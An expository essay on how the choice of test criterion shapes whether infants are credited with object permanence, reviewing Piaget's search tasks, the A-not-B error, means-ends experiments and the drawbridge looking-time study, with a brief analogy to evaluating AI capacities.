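# How Test Criteria Decide Whether an Infant or an AI System Has a Capacity

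## What it means to credit a concept or capacity

Object permanence is the understanding that an object continues to exist, and stays the same object, when the observer cannot perceive it. Adults rely on it when they leave their keys in a drawer. Whether a young infant has it depends, to a surprising degree, on how a psychologist tests for it. For example, an infant of about six months watches a screen rise in front of a box and hide it. When the screen then seems to pass through the place where the box stands, she looks for longer than when the screen stops at the box. Later, someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, and she doesn't try to lift the cloth, although she can lift cloths and grasp toys. The two tests seem to give different answers about whether she has object permanence.

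She is a composite of two sets of findings. The looking result comes from *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985). The infants were between 4 months 24 days and 5 months 26 days old, and the result describes the group rather than every baby in it. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first studied the question systematically, reported the failure to search, and others have found it since. Shinskey (2002) cites several studies in which infants of 5 and 6 months had great difficulty retrieving an object they had just watched someone hide. Researchers have repeated both observations many times but disagree about what to conclude from them.

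### Two claims in one concept

Piaget's object concept has two parts, according to *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (Munakata, McClelland and colleagues, 1997). The infant must understand that objects exist independently of anyone's perception of them, and that they keep their identity when they change location. A child could understand the first part but not the second. Piaget saw something like this in one of his daughters at 15 months, in an episode retold in *Object Concept* (Johnson, 2020). She had seen her father in the garden, but when someone asked her where papa was, she pointed to his office window, as if there were one papa for each place.

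Later work often drops the second part. Shinskey and Munakata, in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, define object permanence as the understanding that objects continue to exist when no longer perceptible. Meltzoff and Moore (2009), in *Numerical identity and the development of object permanence*, keep both parts but argue that a young infant can recognise a returning object as the same one without supposing that it was anywhere in the meantime. For an adult, each implies the other: if the ball that rolls out from behind the sofa is the same ball, it must have been somewhere in between. They compare the infant's world to a flat television screen, where a shape can vanish at an edge and come back, with no hidden space for it to have occupied. They reserve the word permanence for the understanding that an object is in a particular hidden place while it is still out of sight. Because some definitions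 require more than others, the age at which infants "have" the concept can depend on the definition used.

### Why a criterion is necessary

Nobody can observe understanding directly. An adult can at least say where she thinks her keys are, but an infant can look, reach, suck or cry, and each of these has more than one possible cause. Munakata and colleagues compare the problem to planetary motion. Planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but they don't use those laws to work out their next positions. Similarly, an infant's looking can accord with a principle of object permanence even if she has no such principle in a form she could reason with.

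A researcher therefore needs a criterion, meaning an observable result, with its conditions and pass mark, that she takes to show that the capacity is present. Piaget (1954), who used the word himself, chose search for the vanished object in *The Construction Of Reality In The Child*, because he thought searching was the first sign that the infant treated the object as separate from her own actions. His list of telling "behavior patterns" also includes belief in the object's permanence, which is odd because an observer can record the search but has to infer the belief from it.

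The pass mark can matter as much as the choice of behaviour. The effect is easy to see in animal research, where researchers tend to state their pass marks. Yao and Garcia-Pelegrin (2024), in *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks*, gave six hornbills a series of Piaget's tasks with food under one of three cups. A bird passed a task when it chose correctly on 10 of 12 trials in a single session, and it had up to ten sessions to do so. Three of the six birds passed the first task in which the food changed place out of sight. But in the first session of that task, only one bird scored reliably above chance, which required at least 8 correct choices out of 12. A researcher using the same records would therefore credit three hornbills with the ability to follow an unseen movement under the first rule, but only one under the second.

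### The age of success by test

With infants, the choice of test changes the answer much more than that. The table gives approximate ages for five tests that psychologists have used to measure object permanence. The ages for looking and for the dark come from Shinskey and Munakata (2003), except for the earliest looking result, which comes from their later paper on familiar objects, as does the age for covers. *Where's the cookie?*, a study of monkeys, gives the two displacement ages, which are the conventional ranges for the last two of Piaget's six stages.

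| Test | What counts as success | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time | The infant looks longer at an impossible event than at a possible one | 3–5 months (earliest report 2.5) |
| Reaching in the dark | The infant reaches for an object after the lights go out | 5–7 months |
| Lifting a cover | The infant removes a cloth or other barrier to get a hidden object | 8–10 months |
| Visible displacements | The infant searches in the last of several places where she saw the object go | 12–18 months |
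| Invisible displacements | The infant works out where the object went while it moved inside a container | 18–24 months |

In an invisible displacement, the experimenter puts a toy in a small box, moves the box behind a screen, secretly tips the toy out there, and then shows the child the empty box. A child who looks behind the screen has inferred a movement she never saw.

The age of "acquisition" ranges from about 3 months to between 18 and 24 months, depending on the row. The spread is at least 15 months, for a concept children are supposed to acquire within their first two years. The six-month-old passes on the first row, is about the right age for the second, and fails on the rest.

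These ages are less exact than a table makes them look. An age for looking time is typically the youngest at which some group of infants looked longer at the impossible event, while the ages for displacement are ranges for a whole stage. Piaget himself put the start of his last stage at 16 to 18 months, a little earlier than the range later writers give. Tests that don't require reaching also don't always give early ages. Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020), in *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, measured how far infants' pupils widened when an object failed to reappear. They found the expected response at 18 months but not at 10. By that measure, an infant could be lifting covers to find hidden objects months before she passed a test that only requires watching.

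### Competence, performance and auxiliary demands

Most of the table's rows can be read as measuring something besides competence. Competence is the underlying capacity or knowledge a tester hopes to reveal. Performance is what the subject does on a given occasion, and she may fail despite having the competence or succeed without it. Spelke (2001) describes accounts on which infants' capacity to represent objects is continuous throughout infancy and only their capacity to act on objects changes. If those accounts are right, the infant in the cloth test already has the competence, and the later rows record when she develops the other skills needed to show it.

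Those other skills are auxiliary demands, things that a test requires besides the capacity it is meant to measure. Lifting a cloth to get a toy takes two separate actions, the first done only for the sake of the second. Baillargeon and colleagues point out that in Piaget's own studies of action, infants began to coordinate actions this way at about 9 months, which is also about when he found that they start to search. So a six-month-old might well leave the cloth alone whether or not she thinks there is a toy under it. Meltzoff and Moore list four demands that psychologists commonly blame for failed searches: motor skill, coordinating means with ends, understanding the spatial relation between object and cover, and memory span.

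The demand can be quite simple. Infants of 5 to 6 months can pick up a free-standing object but fail to pick up the same object when it sits in plain view on top of a slightly larger one. The accepted explanation was that they do not understand that the upper object is still separate. Diamond and Lee (2000), in *Inability of Five-Month-Old Infants to Retrieve a Contiguous Object*, tested that explanation against a more mundane one, that young infants reach imprecisely and cannot suppress a reflex when their hand brushes the lower object.

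Looking tests have auxiliary demands too. An infant who knows that the box is still there will find the moving screen strange only if she also knows that one solid object cannot pass through another. If the infants in the 1985 experiment had not looked longer at the impossible event, they might still have known that the box was there but not that solid objects cannot pass through each other.

Comparing two tests doesn't isolate the effect of one demand if the tests also differ in another way. Infants reach for objects in the dark before they lift covers to find them, but the need to lift a cloth may not be the whole reason. Munakata and colleagues argue that the tests also differ in what the infant sees. In the dark she sees nothing, whereas a cloth lying flat over a toy gives her some visual evidence that no toy is there. A hidden object may be harder to keep in mind when the scene seems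 to contradict it.

A better check requires the same action but not the capacity being tested. Meltzoff and Moore report that infants of nearly 9 months take the cloth off a toy that is half covered but leave it on a toy that is completely covered. Clumsiness is a poor explanation for that failure. Without such checks, it is too easy to blame a failure on performance. Shinskey and Munakata complain that a defender of early competence can always propose one more performance factor, and that the account explains less each time. They also discuss the possibility that remembering the object and planning the action may draw on the same limited resources. A hard action would then weaken the infant's memory of the hidden object while she acts, as well as mask it, which would blur the distinction between competence and performance.

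### False attribution and false denial

A tester who misreads a performance may credit a capacity that the subject lacks (false attribution) or deny one that she has (false denial). Pätzold and Liszkowski report that search tests have been criticized for underestimating infants, and looking tests for overestimating them. The argument for underestimation, given above, is that searching requires problem-solving that young infants cannot yet do. The argument for overestimation is that an infant could look longer for a reason unrelated to object permanence. Meltzoff and Moore suggest that she may notice a mismatch between the scene after the hiding and her memory of the scene before it, without any view about where the object was in between.

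The table shows that a stricter criterion removes false attributions but adds false denials. Suppose, for illustration only, that infants acquire object permanence at 6 months. A psychologist who relies on looking time credits them with it from about 3 months, and is wrong about every infant between 3 and 6 months. One who waits until they lift a cover, at about 9 months, avoids that mistake but wrongly denies the concept to infants between 6 and 9 months. One who insists on invisible displacements goes on denying it for at least a year. Now suppose that the true age is 12 months. The cover test then credits infants with the concept three months too early instead of three months too late. The number of errors of each kind depends on the true age, which nobody can determine independently of the tests.

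Making a test stricter is also more useful when it rules out a way of passing without the concept. If a psychologist replaced the cloth with a heavy lid, infants would succeed at a later age, but we would learn nothing more about what they understand. Meltzoff and Moore make their search test stricter by hiding the object while it is out of the infant's reach. This also raises the age of success slightly, but it prevents the infant from passing by finishing a movement she began before the object vanished.

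There may be no single true age to find, though the illustration assumed one. Munakata and colleagues think that knowledge of hidden objects comes in degrees and belongs to particular processes, so it can be strong enough to affect looking but too weak to guide a search. Meltzoff and Moore argue that infants treat objects as permanent after some kinds of disappearance before others. If either view is right, a yes or no about the six-month-old is less accurate than saying that the hidden box affects where she looks but the hidden toy does not yet affect what she does with her hands. Some psychologists would say that she has implicit competence, which shows in spontaneous responses such as gaze, but not yet explicit competence, which shows in deliberate action.

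Evaluators have to make the same inference when an AI system passes one test of a capacity and fails another. They can observe only its outputs and internal states. The failure may come from an awkward answer format, and the pass may come from a shortcut that works only on that test. The criterion they choose for crediting the capacity affects whether they are more likely to miss a capacity the system has or credit one it lacks.

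## Evidence from manual search

Piaget developed his account of the object concept by watching his own children, Jacqueline, Lucienne and Laurent, and by hiding and dropping things in front of them. He divided the first two years into six stages. The ages in the table come from Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *Infancy*. Infants start to uncover hidden objects in the fourth stage, but writers disagree about when it begins. Johnson, for example, puts it at about 8 months.

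| Stage | Age | What the infant does when an object vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birth–1 month | Gropes with her lips for a lost nipple |
| 2 | 1–4 months | Keeps looking towards the place where someone disappeared |
| 3 | 4–10 months | Looks or feels for something she has dropped, but does not uncover a hidden object |
| 4 | 10–12 months | Uncovers a hidden object, but may ignore a change of hiding place |
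| 5 | 12–18 months | Searches in the last place where she saw the object go |
| 6 | 18–24 months | Allows for movements of the object that she did not see |

### Piaget's case for search

Infants react to vanished objects long before they uncover them, and Piaget recorded many examples. At 2 months 27 days, Jacqueline watched her mother leave and kept looking in the same direction until she came back. At 6 months, Laurent dropped a box while lying down and looked for it beside him. Around the same time, he learned to find a moving rattle after losing sight of it, by turning his head further in the direction it had been going.

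Piaget did not accept any of these signs as evidence of object permanence, because the infant was only continuing or repeating something she had just been doing. He thought a young infant does not yet separate an object from her own action on it, so she expects the object to come back if she goes on looking or grasps again. In one of his best examples, from the French original of his chapter, *Le développement de la notion d'objet*, Laurent, at 7 months, lost hold of a cigarette box he had been swinging. He looked at his empty hand for a long time, swung it again, and then looked at it again. Piaget thought he was trying to make the box return.

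Piaget looked for a new action that makes sense only if the object is in a particular place. Baillargeon and colleagues illustrate his reasoning with a ball that rolls behind a cushion. An infant who lifts the cushion, pulls it aside or gropes behind it is treating the ball as an object in a location that she could reach in several ways.

Piaget also tried to separate the two explanations by experiment. When Jacqueline was 9 months old, he put an eraser on her lap and, just as she was about to take it, placed his hand between the eraser and her eyes. He did this about ten times. If her finger was already touching the eraser, she carried on until she had it. If not, she withdrew her hand. He concluded that the eraser existed for her only as part of an action already under way. But touching the eraser also let her feel that it was still there, so the result doesn't show whether she kept reaching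 because she had already begun the action or because she could feel the eraser.

Piaget argued that clumsiness does not explain why infants of this age fail to search for hidden objects. Between 4 and 6 months, when Laurent dropped something, he would lower his forearm to feel for it and give up if he didn't find it. But he could find the object if it had fallen against his cheek or chin. Piaget also pointed out that between 3 and 6 months, infants learn to grasp what they see. If they already believed that hidden objects still exist, he argued, they should begin to search then rather than at 9 or 10 months.

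Neither reply is decisive. Laurent can feel where to reach when an object is against his cheek, but not when it is somewhere on the blanket. The delay between grasping and searching may only show that infants cannot yet combine two actions.

Piaget was right that the early signs don't prove object permanence. An infant who keeps looking at the door may have no idea that her mother is on the other side of it. But he also took the lack of any new action as evidence that the infant lacks the concept. An infant who knew that her rattle was somewhere on the blanket, but had only one way of feeling for it, would behave just as Laurent did.

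### The A-not-B error

Infants who have learned to uncover toys still often search for them in the wrong place. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy at one place, A, while the infant watches. After a short wait, the infant reaches for it. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* (Dunn and Bremner, 2019) reports that infants typically get this right on 80 to 90% of trials. After several such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at a second place, B, again while the infant watches, but many infants still search at A. Johnson counts hundreds of successful replications with infants aged 8 to 12 months.

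Piaget thought the error showed that the infant's object concept was still weak. In his view, the infant had found the toy by doing something at A and did not yet think of it as an object with its own path from A to B. However, Harris found that 10-month-old infants made more errors after a 5-second delay than after none. Dunn and Bremner point out that Piaget's account does not explain why a delay should matter. An infant who thinks the toy belongs at A should search there even without a delay.

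If infants make the error because they forget, a longer delay should make it more likely. Adele Diamond, a psychologist who used the task to study brain development, found that infants younger than 7.5 months made the error after delays of less than 2 seconds, while 12-month-olds could cope with more than 10. The delay they could tolerate grew by about 2 seconds a month. But forgetting alone would leave infants guessing between the two places, so it doesn't explain why they prefer A. Diamond therefore proposed that infants also cannot inhibit a reach that has worked before. As evidence, she noted that they sometimes look at B while reaching to A.

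The evidence on inhibition is mixed. Hofstadter and Reznick confirmed that when looking and reaching disagree, looking is more accurate. In other studies that Dunn and Bremner review, infants generally looked where they reached, or did no better on a looking version of the task. Munakata and colleagues note that infants also make the error after only watching someone hide and reveal the toy at A. This is a more serious problem for the inhibition explanation, because those infants have no successful reach to A to inhibit.

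Some infants reach to A even when the toy is in plain view at B. These errors are probably just inaccurate reaching. When Sophian and Yengo (1985) added a third location where the toy had never been, infants who missed a visible toy reached there as often as they reached to A. If the errors are inaccurate reaching, they don't count against the memory explanation, even though the infants had nothing to remember, and they don't favour inhibition.

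Another possibility is that the experimenter misleads infants by smiling, making eye contact and talking to them each time she hides the toy at A, as if teaching them that toys go there. Topál and colleagues (2008) found that 81% of infants made the error when the experimenter communicated in this way. The figure fell to 48% when she sat sideways and didn't communicate, and to 41% when a curtain hid her completely. Dunn and Bremner object that these lower figures are about what random searching between two hiding places would produce. Such odd behavior from an adult may distract and confuse infants rather than make them more accurate.

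Their own experiment stays closer to the usual procedure. They tested 48 infants aged 9 months, and on the B trials the experimenter looked straight ahead, at B, or at A. Few infants made the error when she looked at B. When she looked at A, infants kept making it for longer and turned to her more often. The experimenter's gaze therefore affects the search, but this doesn't prove that her ordinary behaviour causes the error. Looking at B shows infants where the toy is, which would help an infant who had forgotten its location as much as one who had misunderstood the game.

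Smith and colleagues (1999) produced the A-not-B error without hiding a toy. They explain it by the infant's history of reaching and the details of the task, an idea later developed in dynamic field theory. Dunn and Bremner doubt that we can learn anything from the task about how object permanence develops. This may go too far, because when the experimenter does hide a toy, the effect of delay suggests that the infant's memory of its location still matters. But the 1999 result does undermine any inference from the error alone to a weak object concept.

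### The means-ends hypothesis

Infants who make the A-not-B error already uncover hidden toys. Younger infants don't lift a cloth to get the toy under it, and many psychologists have explained this with the means-ends hypothesis, according to which these infants know the toy is there but cannot perform one action as a means to another. Diamond suggested that infants lack this ability at 4 to 5 months and have it by about 8 months, roughly when they begin to search. If she is right, younger infants should succeed when they can get an unseen object with a single reach.

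An experimenter can hide an object by turning off the light. Bower and Wishart (1972) found that 5-month-olds who had seen an object in front of them retrieved it after the lights went out. Hood and Willatts (1986) found that 5-month-olds in the dark reached more often to a place where they had just seen an object than to a place where they had seen none. Shinskey (2002), in *Infants' Object Search*, cites studies in which infants of 6 to 8 months reached in the dark for objects that made a sound. A continuous sound weakens the evidence, since the infant can still perceive the object, but infants also reached when the sound had stopped before they began to search.

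These results fit the means-ends hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Baillargeon and colleagues say that the infants in Bower and Wishart's study could have been finishing a reach they had begun in the light, which is how Piaget would have explained it. Darkness also removes the conflicting sight of the cloth.

A more direct approach is to keep the cover but make it transparent. Bower and Wishart found that 5-month-olds could get a toy from under a transparent cover but not from under an opaque one. This refutes the hypothesis only if the infants lifted the transparent cover on purpose. An infant who can see the toy may reach straight for it and knock the cover aside by accident. Diamond found that infants strongly tend to reach along their line of sight, even when this means hitting the wall of a transparent box that is open on another side.

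Infants of nearly 9 months can retrieve half-covered toys, but the same doubt applies because they can reach for the part they see. A better test would make reaching for the toy useless in both conditions.

### Testing the hypothesis with towels and buttons

Munakata and colleagues put a toy on the far end of a towel, out of reach, and taught 7-month-olds to pull the towel to bring it closer. Parents could help by demonstrating or guiding the infant's hands. To pass the training, an infant had to get the toy within 20 seconds on two trials in a row. The experimenter then placed either a transparent or an opaque screen between the infant and the toy. With either screen, reaching directly for the toy didn't help, and the infant had to pull the towel in the same way.

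Half of the trials had no toy, because infants may pull a towel for fun. The researchers measured how many more times an infant pulled when there was a toy than when there wasn't, out of seven trials of each type. If infants knew that the toy was behind the opaque screen and only had difficulty combining actions, this difference should have been the same for both screens.

The twelve infants pulled the towel more often when there was a toy to retrieve, and this difference was larger with a transparent screen than with an opaque one. With the transparent screen, they pulled it on 73% of trials with a toy and 33% of trials without one. With the opaque screen, the figures were 46% and 36%. The average difference was 2.75 trials for the transparent screen and 0.67 for the opaque one (p = .03, one-tailed). A one-tailed test counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test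 would have given a p-value of about .06, so the first experiment is not strong evidence by itself.

The result also had other possible explanations. Baillargeon suggested that infants might take the opaque screen for a solid wall and think the toy couldn't come through it. Or they might need to see the toy getting closer to keep pulling. The second experiment addressed both. The toy sat on a ledge, and when the infant pressed a button, the ledge dropped and the toy slid under the screen to her. She had to press only once, and the toy didn't have to pass through anything.

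But the infants in both experiments had learned the action with visible toys, so they may not have realised it would also work for hidden ones. In the third experiment, infants learned to press the button with no toy present, and they practised equally with both screens. Their parents then pressed it four times with a toy on the ledge, twice with each screen. The table gives the results of all three experiments, each with twelve infants.

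| Experiment | Transparent screen: toy / no toy | Opaque screen: toy / no toy | Extra retrievals with a toy, out of 7: transparent / opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 73% / 33% | 46% / 36% | 2.75 / 0.67 |
| Button | 54% / 40% | 40% / 43% | 0.92 / −0.17 |
| Button, learned without toys | 67% / 41% | 51% / 50% | 1.75 / 0.08 |

The third experiment gives the clearest result (p < .003, one-tailed). When the screen was opaque, the infants pressed the button on about half of the trials, whether or not there was a toy behind it. Their willingness to press also makes it unlikely that they simply weren't motivated to retrieve a toy they couldn't see.

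Many infants never reached the test because they failed the training criterion. Ten failed in the first experiment and nine in each of the other two, a total of 28, compared with the 36 who took part. The results therefore describe infants who could learn the action fairly quickly. Some of those who failed may have lacked means-ends skill, but others may have failed for different reasons. One infant wouldn't pull the towel for toys during training but afterwards quickly pulled it to get her bottle, and several seemed to be afraid of the noise of the falling ledge. Munakata and colleagues accept that infants' means-ends skills improve and that this probably helps them to search. They argue that the improvement is not enough to explain why infants start to retrieve hidden toys, and the experiments support this claim.

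### Making the search easier

A newly trained skill may use up capacity that the infant needs for remembering the toy, so Shinskey removed the need for the skill. She placed an object in a bowl of water, where the infant could see it, or in a bowl of milk, where it was partly visible or completely hidden. In each case, one straight reach was enough to get it.

Six-month-olds retrieved the object on 83% of trials when it was in water and 85% when it showed above the milk, but on only 27% when the milk hid it. At 10 months, the rates did not differ significantly. The means-ends hypothesis can't explain the younger infants' failure, because they didn't have to remove anything to reach the object.

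The retrieval figures probably exaggerate how much the infants ignored the hidden object. They put a hand in the milk on 79% of trials and touched the object on 54%, twice as often as they lifted it out. An object is harder to pick up when you can't see it. But the infants may have put a hand in the milk just to play, and they looked away from the bowl for 40% of each trial when the object was hidden, compared with 5% when it was in water. They seem to have lost interest in the object as well as having trouble grasping it.

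Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) reported that infants aged 5 to 8 months retrieved a toy more often from behind a transparent curtain than from behind an opaque one. Whether the task used a towel, a button, a bowl or a curtain, infants succeeded more often with the same action when they could see the toy.

Moore and Meltzoff (1999) showed that infants' success depends on how a toy is hidden as well as on whether it is visible. They hid the same toy in the same place, either by moving a cover over it or by carrying it under the cover. Infants found the toy at a younger age when the cover had moved. In both cases the toy ended up under the same cover, and the infant had to make the same movement to get it. Neither a lack of means-ends skill nor a complete lack of the object concept can explain the difference. The result fits Moore and Meltzoff's view that permanence depends at first on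 the kind of disappearance. A more modest explanation is that a toy is harder to keep track of when it moves out of sight than when something covers it.

### Interpreting a success or a failure

Researchers need trials without a toy to interpret successful searches. If Munakata and colleagues had left these out, their third experiment would have seemed to show infants finding a hidden toy half of the time. They also asked parents to hold the infants back until the screen was in place, so that no infant could get the toy by finishing a movement she began while it was visible. With both precautions, success is good evidence that the infant is acting on her memory of the toy. It is weaker evidence for Piaget's full concept, because an infant who finds a toy at A may still look for it there after watching someone hide it at B.

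Failure is harder to interpret. The experiments rule out the idea that 7-month-olds fail to find a hidden toy only because they can't combine two actions, but they don't rule out a limit on memory or attention. In the towel experiment, infants could start to pull after about half a second, but a retrieval took about 11 seconds, which is long enough to forget the toy. Jarrett (2008), in *Do babies understand that things exist when they're out of sight*, describes a later experiment by Moore and Meltzoff in which a noise from the hidden toy didn't help any of the 8.75-month-olds. This counts against forgetting if infants of that age connect the noise with the toy they saw, because the noise should then have reminded them of it.

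Munakata and colleagues concede that a general improvement in memory, attention or processing capacity could explain the results, but they object that such theories usually leave the cause of the improvement unexplained. They suggest instead that the infant's representation of the hidden toy is itself weak at first. These views are hard to distinguish with search tests, because an infant may leave the cloth in place whether it has forgotten the toy, represents it too weakly to act, or thinks it has ceased to exist.

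## Evidence from looking time

Infants can look around from birth, long before they can pull a towel or lift a cloth. Psychologists have therefore used what infants look at, and for how long, to study what they know about hidden objects. In the best-known method, violation of expectation, researchers compare how long infants look at a possible event and an impossible one. If the infants look longer at the impossible event, the researchers take this as a sign that they expected something else to happen.

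Earlier looking tests had not overcome Piaget's objection that infants may only be continuing what they were already doing. T. G. R. Bower and his colleagues reported that when an object went behind a screen and stopped there, 2-month-olds looked ahead to where it would have been if it had kept moving. Baillargeon and colleagues replied that those infants could have just kept moving their eyes in the same direction. Bower also found that 7-week-olds responded differently when a screen gradually covered an object than when the object dissolved or imploded. But infants often see one thing pass in front of another and hardly ever see anything implode, so they may have noticed only that the disappearance was unusual. Baillargeon and colleagues wanted a test that infants could not pass in either of these ways.

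### The drawbridge experiment

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage, where a wooden screen lay flat on the floor, hinged at its far edge. The screen rotated backwards through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the other side, and then rotated back. The experimenters repeated this until the infant lost interest, which psychologists call habituation. A trial usually ended when the infant looked away for two seconds. She counted as habituated when her looking time over three trials in a row fell to half of what it had been on the first three. Infants took about seven trials on average, and only one of the 21 did not meet this criterion within 14.

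The experimenters then put a bright yellow box behind the screen and alternated between two events. In the possible event, the screen rose through 120 degrees, hiding the box on the way, stopped when it reached the box, and came back. In the impossible event, it kept going through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were no longer there. When the screen came back, the box was where it had been.

The illusion depended on a one-way mirror and a second stage, identical except that it had no box. When the first screen touched the box, the experimenters switched the lights so the infant saw a reflection of the second stage, where another screen finished the movement. Adults who did not know about the trick noticed only a brief flicker. The experimenters used both stages during habituation so the flicker would not be new when the infant saw the impossible event.

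An infant who does not keep track of the hidden box should care only about how the screen moves. She has already seen the screen rotate 180 degrees many times, so she should look longer at the new 120-degree movement, which belongs to the possible event. An infant who knows that the box is still there should look longer at the 180-degree movement, because it should seem strange to her even though she has seen it before. Ordinary interest in novelty therefore makes the result the researchers hoped to find less likely.

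The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials, whichever event came first (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = .0004). The p-value means that if infants had no real preference, a difference at least this large would occur in about four experiments out of 10,000. That figure is probably too low. The analysis pooled the leftover variation across trials, which is why the second number in the brackets is 83 although there were only 21 infants. If some infants consistently favour the impossible event more than others do, their repeated looks are not independent evidence. A more cautious analysis would count each infant's average preference once.

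The infants might also have liked the 180-degree movement for its own sake. To check this, the researchers tested another 22 infants with the box behind and to one side of the screen, where neither movement would hit it. These infants showed no overall preference (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = .42). Those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, but those who saw the 120-degree movement first looked equally at both. So the larger movement may have some brief appeal of its own. Baillargeon and colleagues analysed the two experiments separately and did not test whether the preference in one was significantly larger than in the other, although their argument depends on that comparison.

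In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) used a similar procedure with younger infants. The frequent claim that infants represent hidden objects at 3.5 months comes largely from this work. In this version, the screen stopped at 112 degrees in the possible event, and the control infants saw the two movements with no box. This control is less informative than the one from 1985 because the two groups differed in what they saw on the stage as well as in their reasons to be surprised.

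### From longer looking to knowledge of the box

A looking time is a number of seconds. To get from a difference in seconds to the conclusion that infants know the box is there, one has to make several assumptions:

- The difference is not due to chance or to observers who know which event the infant is watching.
- Nothing else about the impossible event holds the infants' attention, such as its extra motion or its familiarity.
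- The infants see that the screen is moving through the place where the box stood.
- They remember the box for at least 3 seconds, the time between its disappearance and the moment when the screen reaches it.
- They take the box to be there still, and do not merely remember that it was there earlier.
- They expect one solid object to stop another.

Baillargeon and colleagues guarded against observer bias. Two observers watched each infant through peepholes from which they could not see the stage, and nobody told them the order of the events. The observers agreed about where the infant was looking 93% of the time. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view, so they could not reveal what was happening on the stage.

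The control experiment does not establish that the infants think the box is still there. At the end of its 180-degree swing, the screen lies flat across the spot where the box stood, and the infant can see that no box is there. She may be reacting only to the difference between what she sees and the scene she remembers, as Meltzoff and Moore suggested for looking tests in general. That explanation would also fit the control result, because the experimenters put a box beside the screen on both stages, so no box went missing. Meltzoff and Moore (1998) accept that young infants represent absent objects but are cautious about crediting them with complex concepts.

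Even on this deflationary reading, the infants remember something about a box they can no longer see. Critics more often object that the box does not affect how long the infants look.

### Motion, familiarity and novelty

In 1985 and 1987, control infants looked about equally at the 180-degree movement and the new, shorter one. This was slightly unexpected. They had lost interest in the 180-degree movement and there was no violation to notice, so they should have preferred the shorter one. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) suggested that infants like to watch more motion, which had cancelled out the novelty of the shorter movement. *Stepping off the pendulum* (Allen and Bickhard, 2013) reviews Rivera et al.'s experiment and several others that challenge the drawbridge result.

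Rivera and colleagues left out the habituation trials so that neither movement would be more familiar. With no box on the stage, infants looked longer at the screen that turned through 180 degrees. With a box in the screen's path, they looked at the 180-degree movement for about as long as without the box. The researchers concluded that infants look longer at the "impossible" event only because it contains more motion.

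The experiment by Rivera and colleagues shows that motion attracts infants, but it does not explain the 1985 result. Both groups in the 1985 study went through the same habituation and saw the same two movements. If motion and novelty cancel out when the box is beside the screen, they should also cancel out when the box is behind it. Rivera and colleagues' own failure to find any effect of the box is a better argument.

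Another objection is that infants do not always prefer what is new. After a brief exposure they often keep looking at the familiar thing, and they switch to the new one only later. The switch comes sooner if the display is simple or the infant is older. In the drawbridge experiment the impossible event repeats the familiar movement, so infants who had not seen enough of that movement might prefer the impossible event only because it is familiar.

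Several researchers tested this idea in 2000. Schilling gave infants of 4 and 6 months either 7 or 12 familiarisation trials and found that their later preference depended on their age and the number of trials. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling divided 5.5-month-olds into three groups. One group first saw the screen turning without a box, another saw the possible event, and the third saw the impossible event. Each group then saw the other two events. This design let them estimate separately how familiarity, motion, the presence of the box and impossibility affected looking. The infants' looking depended on how many trials they had seen, on changes in the screen's rotation and on whether a box was present, but impossibility made no detectable difference.

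Cashon and Cohen tested 8-month-olds, giving them up to 20 trials to habituate. Infants who habituated fully looked longer at the possible event, which showed a new movement. Those who had not habituated after 20 trials looked longer at the impossible event, as Baillargeon's infants had done. This is what we would expect if Baillargeon's infants preferred the familiar movement.

But the result is hard to take as evidence that the infants did not know about the box, because by 8 months many infants are starting to search under covers. If 8-month-olds who can represent hidden objects still look longer at the possible event, the drawbridge test can miss the capacity in infants who have it. Cashon and Cohen may have found such a case, as well as a possible reason the test credits the capacity to infants who lack it.

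The familiarity explanation also does not easily explain the 1985 experiment, in which 20 of the 21 infants met the criterion for habituation. The control infants met the same criterion and did not prefer the familiar movement overall, which is evidence against the objection that the criterion was too lenient. The table compares what each explanation predicts for the two groups, assuming that the position of the box does not affect how interesting infants find the screen's movement.

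| Explanation | Box in the screen's path | Box beside the path |
|---|---|---|
| Infants know the box is still there | Longer at 180° | Equal, or longer at 120° |
| Infants notice that the box is missing from its place | Longer at 180° | Equal, or longer at 120° |
| Infants prefer more motion, but novelty cancels this out | Equal | Equal |
| Infants prefer the familiar movement | Longer at 180° | Longer at 180° |
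| What infants did in 1985 | Longer at 180° | Equal overall |

Neither perceptual explanation predicts both results. A critic could still argue that a box directly behind the screen complicates the scene and so prolongs infants' preference for the familiar, but that claim would need separate evidence.

Baillargeon has often replied to failed replications by pointing to differences in her critics' procedures, such as a darker or brighter room, a distance of 100 cm between infant and screen instead of 65 cm, or a wait of 10 seconds between trials instead of 2 or 3. Allen and Bickhard ask why an infant who understands that the box is still there should be so sensitive to such details. Their question is fair, but poor viewing conditions or a long wait could weaken an infant's attention whatever she understands. If small changes can abolish the effect, we can learn little about infants from a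 single failure to find it, and a single success needs careful repetition.

Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner (2004) responded that habituation in the critics' experiments might involve a different mental system from habituation in theirs. Allen and Bickhard object that we can tell which system is involved only by assuming one interpretation of the experiment or the other. They are right that this defence adds nothing unless someone can identify the two systems independently. Wang and colleagues also raised a more useful question, whether violation-of-expectation tests need habituation at all. Without habituation, neither event is familiar, so a preference for familiarity cannot explain the result, though a preference for motion still can.

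### What a cognitive explanation has to rule out

Marshall Haith, a developmental psychologist, wanted a general rule for such disputes. He argued that researchers who explain looking times by what infants know "must fend off every possible perceptual interpretation" first. Spelke, who had helped to design the drawbridge experiment, replied in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998) that no experiment in any science can eliminate every alternative, because there are infinitely many.

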